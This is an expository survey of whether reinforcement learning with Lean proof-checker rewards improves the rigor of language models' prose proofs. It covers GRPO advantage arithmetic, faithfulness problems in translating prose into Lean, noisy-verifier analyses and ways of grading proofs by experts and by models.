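# Do Lean-verified rewards make language models' natural-language proofs more rigorous?

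## Informal proofs, Lean, and the ways a Lean verdict can reach a model's prose

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows its conclusion must be true. Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs for other people to read, in ordinary language mixed with symbols. Large language models learned mathematics largely from such writing and write proofs the same way. Fewer proofs are written as code for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step. Models have become very good at writing Lean proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, whose original proof ran to 129 pages.

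Lean checks proofs automatically, so developers can use its verdict as a reward in training. The model attempts many proofs, and training makes attempts like the ones Lean accepts more likely. This can clearly improve the model's Lean code, but it is much less certain that it improves the model's prose proofs, which are what most people will read.

### Informal proofs and their faults

DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish informal from formal proofs in the usual way. An informal proof mixes natural language and mathematical symbols and leaves many inferences implicit. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed system, with every dependency explicit enough for a machine to check. The omissions in an informal proof are acceptable if its intended reader can fill them in. The published proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result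 in combinatorics, takes about 13,000 words and has seventeen labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements. DeDeo and Duede count at least 910 separate declarations in the Lean version, which few people would want to read in full.

Rigor, for present purposes, is the absence of three faults: unjustified steps, vague passages in place of argument, and false claims.

An unjustified step is a definite claim that the argument needs but gives no reason for. *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, includes an example from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model built to write Lean, whose prose human experts also examined. The model had to show that a group with 396 elements cannot be simple, meaning that it must have a normal subgroup other than itself and the trivial one. It counted the elements in certain subgroups, got more than 396 and declared a contradiction. The count is right only if those subgroups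 share nothing except the identity element, which the model never proved. Proving it is a difficult and central part of the problem.

Vague passages are harder to assess because they may contain no definite claim to test. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a "vague argument" as one that relies on intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious". One of its examples is a series that "obviously" converges because its terms get smaller. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also get smaller, but their sum grows without limit. False claims are the simplest of the three. An example from the same paper is inferring a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d, which fails for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, d = 5.

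A single fault can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes model proofs as "fluently wrong", with the error in a few unjustified claims on which the whole argument depends. In an audit of eight such proofs, every one failed because the model had slipped in an unjustified premise.

A rival definition bases rigor on formal proof, which would make Lean relevant from the start. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) review this position, which philosophers call the Standard View, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. In Yacin Hamami's version, an informal proof is rigorous exactly when someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. On that view, a reward for formal proof looks very close to a reward for rigor. Critics reply that mathematicians seldom formalize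 their proofs and seldom write them so that the formal version is apparent. Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that formalizability is not what gives a proof its value. The question about training does not depend on settling this dispute, because a competent reader can look for the three faults with or without a formal translation.

### What Lean checks

A Lean user states a theorem in Lean's language and then proves it, usually with tactics, which are commands that search for or build a piece of the proof. Some tactics are elaborate programs, but nobody has to trust them because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a tactic must produce a proof that Lean's small core, the kernel, can check. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

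That guarantee has limits. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a theorem can pass in the editor while a lemma it depends on still relies on `sorry`, so a training system has to check for it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, which need stricter checks. It also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which the kernel checks, from what the theorem's statement means, which the kernel does not check.

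Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal mathematics, either a statement or a whole proof, into a formal language such as Lean. The translation can be valid Lean and still change the meaning of the original. Systems such as *Mathesis* (2025) translate problem statements. Mathesis was trained on two signals, whether the Lean is syntactically valid and whether it means the same as the original, and the
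 second is harder to get right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, found statements with a missing hypothesis and one that kept an inequality but dropped the request to say when equality holds. The choice of number system can also change a problem. Subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so n − n³ would equal 0 for every n, and any theorem about its divisibility would be trivial.

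### One theorem and three informal proofs

Take the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. Here are three informal proofs.

- Proof A: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6.
- Proof B: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers, which is clearly divisible by 6.
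- Proof C: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. One of the three is itself divisible by 6, so the product is too.

Proof A is rigorous by ordinary standards. It omits the step that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6 because 2 and 3 have no common factor, but almost any reader will supply that. Proof B has the word "clearly" in place of an argument, so it skips the entire content of the theorem. Proof C rests on a false claim. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 are a counterexample, since none of them is divisible by 6, although their product, 24, is. All three proofs reach a true conclusion from the same correct factorization.

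Now give the theorem to Lean. The remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, so it is enough to try the six possibilities. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the values are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. In Lean this takes one line,

`have h : ∀ m : ZMod 6, m^3 - m = 0 := by decide`

and a few more to carry the result back to the integers. `ZMod 6` is arithmetic with remainders modulo 6, and `decide` is a tactic that here works through the six cases.

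Lean users do prove such things this way. Smith (2025) began a forum thread, *A simple number theory problem to practice lean basics*, asking how to show that n⁷ − n is divisible by 42. Smith was working through the primes 2, 3 and 7 by hand. An experienced user, Kenny Lau, posted a "standard" proof that moves to remainders modulo 42 and uses `decide` to check them "by brute force".

The Lean proof for 6 never mentions consecutive integers, and it would be the same if the model had written Proof A, B or C beside it, or nothing at all. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a botched version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. They write that a correct Lean proof of the theorem "tells us nothing" about the botched one. A milder case is *A Formal Proof That n5 − n Is Divisible by 30* (2026), a short paper from an automated pipeline that produces prose and Lean together. Its prose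 gives two arguments, a check of thirty remainders and an alternative using Fermat's little theorem, and its Lean code carries out only the first. The alternative is correct, but the code would compile even if it were not, and the paper still concludes that machine verification leaves "no informal gaps".

### From a pass or fail to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A formal reward comes from the verdict of a proof assistant or a logic solver, which is a program that decides whether one set of statements follows from another.

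An outcome reward cannot distinguish between the three proofs. Suppose the problem is to find the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every integer n. The answer is 6, and a model that reaches it by reasoning as in Proof C receives the full reward. When the task is to prove a statement, there may be no final answer to compare.

Many of the experiments on formal rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm samples a group of G answers to the same problem, gives each a reward rᵢ, and computes how far each one stands above or below the group:

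Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

This number is the answer's advantage. Suppose the model writes eight Lean proofs of one theorem, and each earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. If two pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in the passing proofs and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. If seven of the eight had passed, the one failure would have had the largest advantage in magnitude, about −2.65, compared with +0.38 for each success. A limit on the size of each step, and usually a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, keep the changes gradual.

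If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a refinement that discards such groups of attempts. Tan also shows that training follows the verdict literally. In one programming task Tan used, the formal specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the program that passed returned 0.

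Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer has a paragraph of explanation followed by a Lean proof that passes, training makes the paragraph more likely too, whether it resembles Proof A or Proof C.

### Four routes from the verdict to the prose

The most direct route is to translate the model's prose into Lean and check the translation. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) does this step by step, returning errors to the translating model for up to five rounds. This raised the share of translations that run from 60% to 87%, though a translation that runs may still be inaccurate. The model is then trained to imitate the solutions that Lean verified, and afterwards on pairs of better and worse solutions, also sorted by Lean's verdicts. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system,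 VeriCoT, which translates reasoning steps into first-order logic and trains on the ones a solver validates. A faithful translation of Proof C would fail at its false claim, but Proof B could pass if a capable translator supplied the argument missing from the prose.

The model doesn't need a translator if it writes a checkable formal statement beside each step of its prose. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, first prompted a model with 7 billion parameters to put Lean code after its reasoning steps. Few of the scripts compiled, and those that did relied on generic tactics and matched the prose badly. Their method, PRoSFI, therefore requires only that each step include an identifier, a list of the premises and earlier steps it depends on, the name of a logical rule and a conclusion in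 formal notation. A prover then checks whether the conclusion follows. The reward is 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues reward individual steps. Their solver looks for a case where everything a step depends on is true but its conclusion is false, and the step passes this test only if no such case exists. A test of this kind would find the counterexample n = 3 in Proof C. They also require each step to apply a single named rule, which should stop a leap like the one in Proof B. A later step can build only on conclusions that have already passed, and when the final answer is right, steps it does not depend on get no credit. Both experiments use logic puzzles whose premises are available in formal notation, a much easier setting than ordinary mathematics.

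In both of those arrangements, the reward depends on something tied to the prose. In most training of Lean provers, however, developers reward the model only for Lean proofs, so any improvement in its informal proofs is transfer. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use no natural-language guidance and set the reward to 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if not, with extra credit or blame for individual tactics. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) likewise bases its main reward on whether the proof compiles, using problems that an autoformalizer has translated into Lean. Other provers do write prose along the way. Kimina-Prover, for example, mixes natural-language reasoning with pieces of Lean code, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Since GRPO applies its advantage to the whole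 answer, a proof that passes can also reinforce the prose written with it. This is one way transfer might happen, although the reward does not depend on whether the prose is complete or even true.

The last route uses Lean's verdicts to train a second language model as a grader. The grader can score any informal proof without a proof assistant, and its scores become the reward. *DeepSeekMath* also trained a reward model to score new responses, but used a cruder training signal, judgements of whether final answers were correct. What the Lean verdicts were about determines whether the grader learns to detect missing arguments or only to recognise surface features of solutions that tend to pass.

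### The question

Training by any of these routes can improve a model's Lean code, its final answers, or the rigor of its informal proofs, and research papers often report only one or two of these improvements. Kim and Yun improved a prover's Lean code, raising its success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. A higher score on problems with numerical answers means the model gets more answers right, but Proof C shows that a right answer may be little evidence of sound reasoning.

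Chen and colleagues separately measure how often the final answer is right, how often an output earns the full formal reward, and how often the answer is right and every reasoning step is valid, which they call soundness. They warn that full reward does not guarantee soundness, because the formal statements may not cover everything in the prose. They use another language model to judge soundness because human marking at that scale is rarely feasible.

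The question is whether training with formal rewards makes a model write informal proofs with fewer unjustified steps, vague passages and false claims than it otherwise would. The natural test is to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with a formal reward and one with an outcome reward, ask both for prose proofs of theorems neither has seen, and have readers mark the faults without knowing which model wrote which proof. In the n³ − n example, the formal reward has worked if the model writes Proof A more often and B and C less often, even when nobody is going to run Lean on the result.

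## What a Lean-based reward can and cannot teach about prose

There are good reasons both to expect and to doubt that a formal reward will make prose proofs more rigorous. Most of them depend on how much more often a rigorous proof earns the reward than a sloppy one.

### The case for transfer

Lean checks only the formal text, so confident wording cannot make a bad inference compile. A human or language-model grader may let "it is clear that" pass because the rest of the proof reads well, and a model trained on such grades can learn to sound right. A Lean-based reward does not encourage this unless the wording also influences whatever translates the prose into formal text.

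The model also loses reward when the translator preserves a gap in its proof. For example, if the prose asserts a bound without a reason, and the translator copies the assertion into Lean without proving it, the check fails and training makes that passage less likely. Proofs that include the reason pass more often, so over many problems the model should learn to include such reasons.

Training might help even without a translator, if the prover plans in prose before it writes the code. A model that names the lemma, checks its hypotheses and covers every case in its plan has more to use when writing the code than one that just writes that the result "clearly follows". Careful plans should therefore lead to proofs that compile more often, and training should reinforce them. This can improve ordinary proofs only if the plan affects whether the Lean compiles and the model keeps the habit when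 it won't be writing Lean afterwards. The plan hardly matters on theorems as easy as the n³ − n one, but it should help on harder theorems that automation can't prove.

### How a faulty proof can pass

The main objection is that the reward depends on the proof's Lean translation, which may not contain the errors in the prose. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover may derive c directly from a, skipping the faulty intermediate step. Or the Lean statement may differ from the prose, so the prover proves something else.

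Their system breaks a proof into small transitions and uses Lean's evidence only when a separate check finds the formal statement faithful to the prose. On 350 olympiad problems, it identified the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.4% of the time. The same language model reading the prose directly was right 72.3% of the time. The system's accuracy fell to 60.9% without the small transitions and to 70.9% with a looser faithfulness check. Both figures are below 72.3%, so using Lean with either of these changes was less accurate than reading the prose directly.

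*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed only from the verdict of the logic solver Z3 can distinguish a faithful encoding of a problem from an unfaithful one that gets the same verdict. The score must be equal for both, so it can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The same reasoning applies to a pass or fail from Lean. Distinguishing the two encodings requires comparing them with the original text.

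Lean's automation closes gaps that a reader would object to. For example, a single call to the tactic `nlinarith`, which searches for proofs of inequalities, can supply an argument that the prose left out. Lean also requires steps that a reader would skip. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, give the example of arguments "true by symmetry", which people accept as rigorous but which can take a long formal proof. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, saw students write a matrix factorization P = UΣV without giving the dimensions. Their system could then treat the letters as arbitrary variables, such as real numbers, and reject the step. A model trained on such verdicts might learn to state the size of every matrix, which is harmless, but still omit arguments that the automation can fill in.

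Finally, a model can learn to write one way in Lean and another way for people. Language models change style on request, and an instruction to write Lean is a very clear cue. Training that rewards only Lean doesn't directly reward or penalize what the model writes without that cue. Some spillover seems likely, since the same parameters produce both kinds of text, but it could make the prose either more or less rigorous. For example, Lean training rewards leaving tedious steps to a tactic, and the same habit in English would be to write "a routine calculation shows" without giving the calculation.

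### How strong the signal is

A small calculation shows how these arguments weigh against each other. Suppose the model samples many proofs of one theorem, and a share p of them are rigorous while the rest have a gap. After translation, Lean passes a rigorous proof with probability a and a gappy one with probability b. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the mean reward is

m = pa + (1 − p)b

and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, the expected GRPO advantages are

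rigorous proof: (a − m) / √(m(1 − m))

gappy proof: (b − m) / √(m(1 − m))

As an illustration, suppose 30% of the model's proofs are rigorous (p = 0.3). With a good translator, 90% of rigorous proofs pass (a = 0.9) and 10% of gappy ones do (b = 0.1), so the mean reward is 0.34. Rigorous proofs then get an advantage of about +1.18 and gappy ones about −0.51, and training strongly favours rigour. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the advantages shrink to about +0.14 and −0.06. If those two values are swapped, so that gappy proofs pass slightly more often, the advantages become about −0.14 and +0.06, and training moves the model towards gaps.

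The difference between the two advantages simplifies to (a − b)/√(m(1 − m)), so its sign depends only on whether a is larger than b. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same expression and follow it through training. In their model the share of good answers changes at a rate proportional to

p²(1 − p)² × (a − b) / √(m(1 − m)).

On this formula, the model initially improves about eight times more slowly with the weaker translator in the example than with the good one. The end point is the same, because any positive a − b eventually drives out the bad answers. If p is zero, the model doesn't improve, because training can't reinforce a rigorous proof that the model never writes. Rad and colleagues tested the boundary at a = b by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted verdicts. Accuracy rose when a was above b and fell when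 it was below.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found considerable tolerance for noisy verdicts. The average score on unit tests peaked at 0.892 with 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, and at 0.851 with 40% wrong in each direction. But it still peaked at 0.781 with 50% wrong in each direction, when verdicts are no better than coin tosses, so the tolerance is less impressive than it looks.

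Assuming that a translator's errors are random is also optimistic, because they depend on the kind of fault in the proof. Suppose that 30% of the sampled proofs are rigorous, 40% skip a true step that automation can supply, and 30% contain a false claim. Suppose also that the first two kinds pass with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.2. The proofs with false claims then get an average advantage of about −0.87, while the other two kinds both get +0.37. Training would remove the false claims but reinforce the proofs with gaps as strongly as the rigorous ones. It might even favor the proofs with gaps, which are the most common kind here, because Rad and colleagues also find that among kinds of answer that pass equally often, the one that was most common at the start takes over.

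Errors may also come in clusters. If Lean's library lacks a definition that a theorem needs, every attempt in the group may fail, and the model then learns nothing from that theorem. Earlier analyses of noisy rewards assumed that errors were independent across attempts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines that assumption on 24,998 real groups of eight attempts.

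### What translators do to a and b

Patel and colleagues tested LeanTutor on short proofs in elementary arithmetic, which they wrote to resemble students' work. They made the incorrect proofs by deleting a step near the end. Their best step-by-step version matched a reference translation at every step in 18.0% of correct proofs. In 30.1% of incorrect proofs, it translated the earlier steps properly and the bad step then produced a compiler error, so a higher figure is better. Neither figure is a pass rate, so they can't be used as values of a and b, and they don't show that Lean rewards proofs with gaps.

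The closest available estimate of *a* comes from a variant that translated each proof in one go. Of 150 correct proofs, 50 compiled in full, which puts *a* at about 0.33. Only 40 of the 150 translations matched the reference steps, so at least ten of those that compiled did not match them. There is no corresponding estimate of *b*. The translator was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would presumably do much better.

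LeanSide, a later system from the same university, comes closer to the ideal. Guo and colleagues collected 137 proofs from students on a linear algebra course. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct, and the system accepted 41 of those, so a was about 0.73. It rejected the other 15, marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. It accepted very few flawed proofs. If b were 0.05, which is a guess, then with p = 0.3 the advantages would be about +1.09 and −0.47, nearly as good as in the first example.

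Lean alone did not achieve this. For each problem, the researchers prepared a small library of lemmas and labelled those that matched items in the marking scheme. If the prover needed more than two labelled lemmas to complete a student's proof, the system called the proof incomplete, even though Lean had accepted the result. Measuring how much Lean had to add is a sensible way to detect a gap, but it takes preparation for every problem. Some faults also disappeared earlier, during translation into Lean. The translation was unfaithful for 22 of the 117 incorrect steps, often because the Lean code wouldn't compile until the translator had corrected a slip such as a missing transpose.

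LeanSide's figures also suggest how b could exceed a. The system wrongly rejected about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. If that risk applies independently to every stated step, a twelve-step proof passes about 61% of the time and a four-step proof about 85%. If the short proof is the long one with most of the reasons left out, and automation can supply them, then the more careful proof is less likely to pass because it has more steps that could be wrongly rejected.

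Without LeanSide's precautions, a and b can be very close. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) took correct proofs from two sets of problems, made one small edit to each, and had seven models translate them into Lean. One kind of edit deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, and another changed a number. The table shows the percentage of translations that compiled for three of the models. Gemini-3.1-Pro is a general-purpose language model, while ProofBridge and ProofFlow are built to translate proofs.

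| Translator and problem set | Intact proofs | One justification deleted | One number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, miniF2F | 46.3 | 40.3 | 48.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, MATH-500 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 57.9 |
| ProofBridge, miniF2F | 37.3 | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| ProofBridge, MATH-500 | 33.2 | 37.5 | 33.9 |
| ProofFlow, miniF2F | 26.6 | 19.4 | 17.4 |
| ProofFlow, MATH-500 | 27.4 | 22.4 | 19.6 |

If we treat the intact proofs in the first row as rigorous and set p = 0.3, the deleted justification gives advantages of about +0.09 and −0.04, and the changed number gives −0.03 and +0.01. These estimates are rough because the columns cover different subsets of the problems, and the six-point drop in the first row is little more than one standard error. Also, some edited proofs were still valid, and a translation containing `sorry` counted as compiling. ProofFlow, which maps how the steps depend on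 one another and formalizes them separately, shows a clearer drop of five to nine points. Its advantages for a changed number on miniF2F would be about +0.16 and −0.07, which is still a weak signal.

The differences were small because the translators mostly repaired the damaged proofs. On miniF2F, where Gui and colleagues could tell what had happened to a deleted justification, the seven models had supplied a new one in 57% to 86% of cases, sometimes with a single tactic. Gemini restored the original number in 96% of the comparable cases where one had been changed. One edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge translated this as 4 = 2². The researchers had asked for Lean that compiles, as people normally do. Asking the translators to preserve errors might have prevented some of these repairs.

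Style affected Gemini's rate about as much as rigor did. When another model rewrote the miniF2F problems and proofs as numbered steps without changing the mathematics, the rate rose from 46.3% to 53.7%, slightly more than it fell when a justification was missing. A model in training could get that gain by changing its layout.

Giving the translator more attempts can raise a, the pass rate for intact proofs, but it also helps gappy proofs pass. With eight tries per proof, the share of intact miniF2F proofs for which ProofBridge produced something that compiled rose from 38% to 87%. If a gappy proof has a 10% chance of passing on each try, eight independent tries give it a 57% chance of passing at least once. Sending compiler errors back to the translator until the code works also helps both kinds of proof.

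A pass can mean even less if the translator also chooses the statement. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, used Lean to judge final answers and found that only about 43% of the resulting formal proofs were faithful to the problem. The others proved something irrelevant or a triviality of the form X = X. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* says that rewarding the translator for code that type-checks encourages more such output, which it describes as valid but "semantically vacuous". Fixing the theorem statement in advance prevents the translator from substituting an irrelevant or trivial one, though translation can still change the steps of the proof.

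A failed Lean check is ambiguous as well. Bourigault and colleagues point out that it may come from a bad translation, a missing library fact or a timeout, so they leave such cases undecided, as do Wang and colleagues. The usual training reward gives these cases a zero, the same as a false proof. A reward could instead penalise a step only when Lean proves its negation or finds a counterexample. That would penalise fewer good proofs, but it would still let through true claims stated without an argument.

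### Telling transfer from purely formal gains

If training raises a model's score on a Lean benchmark, that may be only weak evidence that its prose proofs have improved. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics, argues that informal and formal benchmarks "test different objects". A formal benchmark tests whether a statement follows within Lean's logic and libraries, while an informal one tests a final answer or how well a written argument meets a marking scheme. The survey concludes only that better informal scores do not by themselves demonstrate an ability to write formal proofs. The converse seems just as sound, since a proof can compile without any accompanying prose.

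This argument is about evidence and leaves open whether transfer happens. Scores on two tests that measure different things can still rise together if the same skill helps with both. Jiang and colleagues say that methods brought from informal reasoning into formal proving must be evaluated in the proof assistant. By the same standard, a claim that formal training improves prose needs a test on prose, such as the comparison of two copies of one model described earlier.

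The types of faults in that comparison would be more informative than the total. If the reward works through translation, false claims should become rarer first, while unjustified steps that a tactic can fill should persist. Limiting the automation during training should reduce those steps as well, because it lowers b. If the model is learning to plan, the improvement should be greatest on theorems that automation can't finish, and it should appear even without a translator. An experimenter could test the planning explanation by replacing the model's plan with a faulty one before it writes the Lean. If just as many proofs compile, the code doesn't depend on the plan, and there is little reason to expect the reward to improve the plan.

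Any improvement can also depend on the prompt. If the model's explanations beside Lean code become more careful but its proofs for human readers don't, it has learned a style that it uses only with Lean. Readers should also compare proofs of similar length, or grade only the steps the argument needs, because a model that has learned to spell out trivial steps may look more careful than it is. The clearest sign that the model has improved only at formal proof would be that Lean accepts more of its proofs while readers find the same faults in its prose proofs of the same theorems.

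## How rigor in informal proofs is measured

Researchers can measure the rigor of a model's prose proofs by having experts or a language model grade them, or by translating individual steps into a formal language and checking those. In most published results, researchers combine unjustified steps, vague passages and false claims into one score, which can hide a change in the kinds of faults a model's proofs contain after training with a formal reward.

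### Expert marks

Experts often mark proofs on the 0 to 7 scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used that scale for ProofBench, a collection of 435 marked proofs. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof for each of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted a marking scheme for every problem from human solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality. Five people with strong competition backgrounds marked the proofs, using the scheme as a guide so that a valid but unusual method could still earn full marks. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

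One of the schemes, for a problem about polynomials, can give the same mark to proofs with different faults. It awards points for four stages of the argument and deducts one point for a minor gap. It also caps the mark at 6 if the proof reduces the problem to a simpler case without justification, and at 5 if a lemma is flawed. A mark of 6 could therefore mean an unjustified reduction or a minor gap elsewhere.

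The same thing would happen with the three proofs that n³ − n is divisible by 6. Suppose a scheme gives 2 points for the factorization and 5 for showing that the product is divisible by 6. Proof A gets 7, while Proof B, which says "clearly", and Proof C, which makes a false claim, each get 2. If training turned a model's false claims into vague ones, its score wouldn't change.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, another widely used test. It has 30 basic problems and 30 advanced ones, 18 of which are new, so models can't have memorized their solutions. The suggested scores are 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 for anything worse. Experts may give any whole number, but if they keep to these four, the average mainly reflects how often a model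 produces an essentially complete proof.

Experts also disagree about how much detail a proof needs. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, reports agreement between human markers of only 0.61 to 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, treats clarity of presentation separately from correctness. Under clarity, it notes that one model's solutions were often too short and left out important details. Readers would disagree about whether such omissions are a matter of style or leave steps unjustified.

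### Learned graders

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a learned grader instead. Ma and colleagues tested several on ProofBench, varying what each received besides the problem and the proof. The results below compare the marks given by o3, their best grader, with the experts' marks.

| Extra material for the grader | Average error (points) | Within one point | Average bias (points) |
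|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, o3 graded proofs almost a point too high on average. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did, and providing both removed nearly all of the bias.

Their final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Its average error is 0.926 points, compared with 0.981 for a typical single run, and its mark is within a point of the experts' mark 77.7% of the time. Combining runs therefore improves grading much less than adding a marking scheme does. These figures come from a favorable setting, because the grader had the same schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme for the same problem,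 it agreed less with the experts.

Repeated runs matter more for a noisier grader. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the correlation with human marks on 90 proofs was 0.563 for one run of a Nemotron model and 0.726 for the mean of five runs. Adding a Gemini grader raised the correlation above 0.8. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that a panel that must be unanimous accepts fewer bad proofs than one that decides by majority vote, but also fewer good ones.

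A learned grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs. Luong and colleagues built one by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro reference solutions and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, its average scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four quality categories of roughly equal size without those aids, and the best model was right 54.0% of the time. The missing aids explain part of the difference, and the rest comes from averaging, which cancels random errors. A grader like this may be good enough to compare two trained models if its errors don't consistently favor one of them.

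Some grading errors run in one direction. In Dekoninck and colleagues' evaluation of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while the final human-reviewed score was 47.0%. For GPT-5.4's much better proofs, both scores were 95.2%. With Gemini as the only grader, the gap between the two models would have been 29 points instead of 48. A grader that overscores mainly weak proofs can therefore hide much of a real improvement.

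Graders' favoritism towards their own proofs seems to be a smaller problem. Gemini added 19 points to Claude's score but only 11 to its own. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, also found that self-preference was too small to explain how much models inflate grades.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, have a good design for testing whether learned graders can tell types of fault apart. They inserted errors, such as imprecise notation and unjustified uses of lemmas, into correct solutions to USAMO 2025 problems, producing 48 flawed proofs with known faults. Their main results, however, compare total grades. Experts agreed with each other at 0.76 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. With standard grading methods, the models scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and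 at most 0.53 without them.

A grader's labels may be inaccurate. When Ma and colleagues examined ProofGrader's mistakes, they found that it often mistook a fatal logical error for a minor justification problem. Fault counts from such a grader could show fewer false claims and more unjustified steps even if neither had changed.

### Formal checks of individual steps

Checking a proof's steps in Lean or another formal language can locate a fault and sometimes identify its type. LeanSide, for example, labels incorrect steps and incomplete proofs separately.

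Such a check finds false claims, like the one in Proof C, most easily. Unjustified steps are harder to find because the prover may supply the missing argument. Proof B would then pass, although an expert using the marking scheme above would give it 2 out of 7.

Vague passages are even harder to translate, because a sentence that appeals to intuition and makes no definite claim gives the translator nothing to formalize. The translator can skip the sentence or invent a precise claim that the model never made, and the proof may pass either way. Ma and colleagues grade prose directly, partly because they consider automatic translation into formal languages brittle.

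### Final answers and proofs

Models could answer competition problems correctly well before they could prove much. In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* evaluated 11 reasoning models on proofs for the USAMO 2025 problems. Such models were already doing well in contests with numerical answers, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best one released before the olympiad scored just under 5% on it. Later that year, Luong and colleagues found that Grok 4 got 73.1% of short-answer problems right but earned only 18.6% of the marks on advanced proof problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.8% and 3.8%, respectively. The two sets contained different problems, so some of this gap reflects a difference in difficulty.

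Comparing models avoids part of that problem because they are all tested on the same two sets. Dekoninck and colleagues report these scores from 2026.

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
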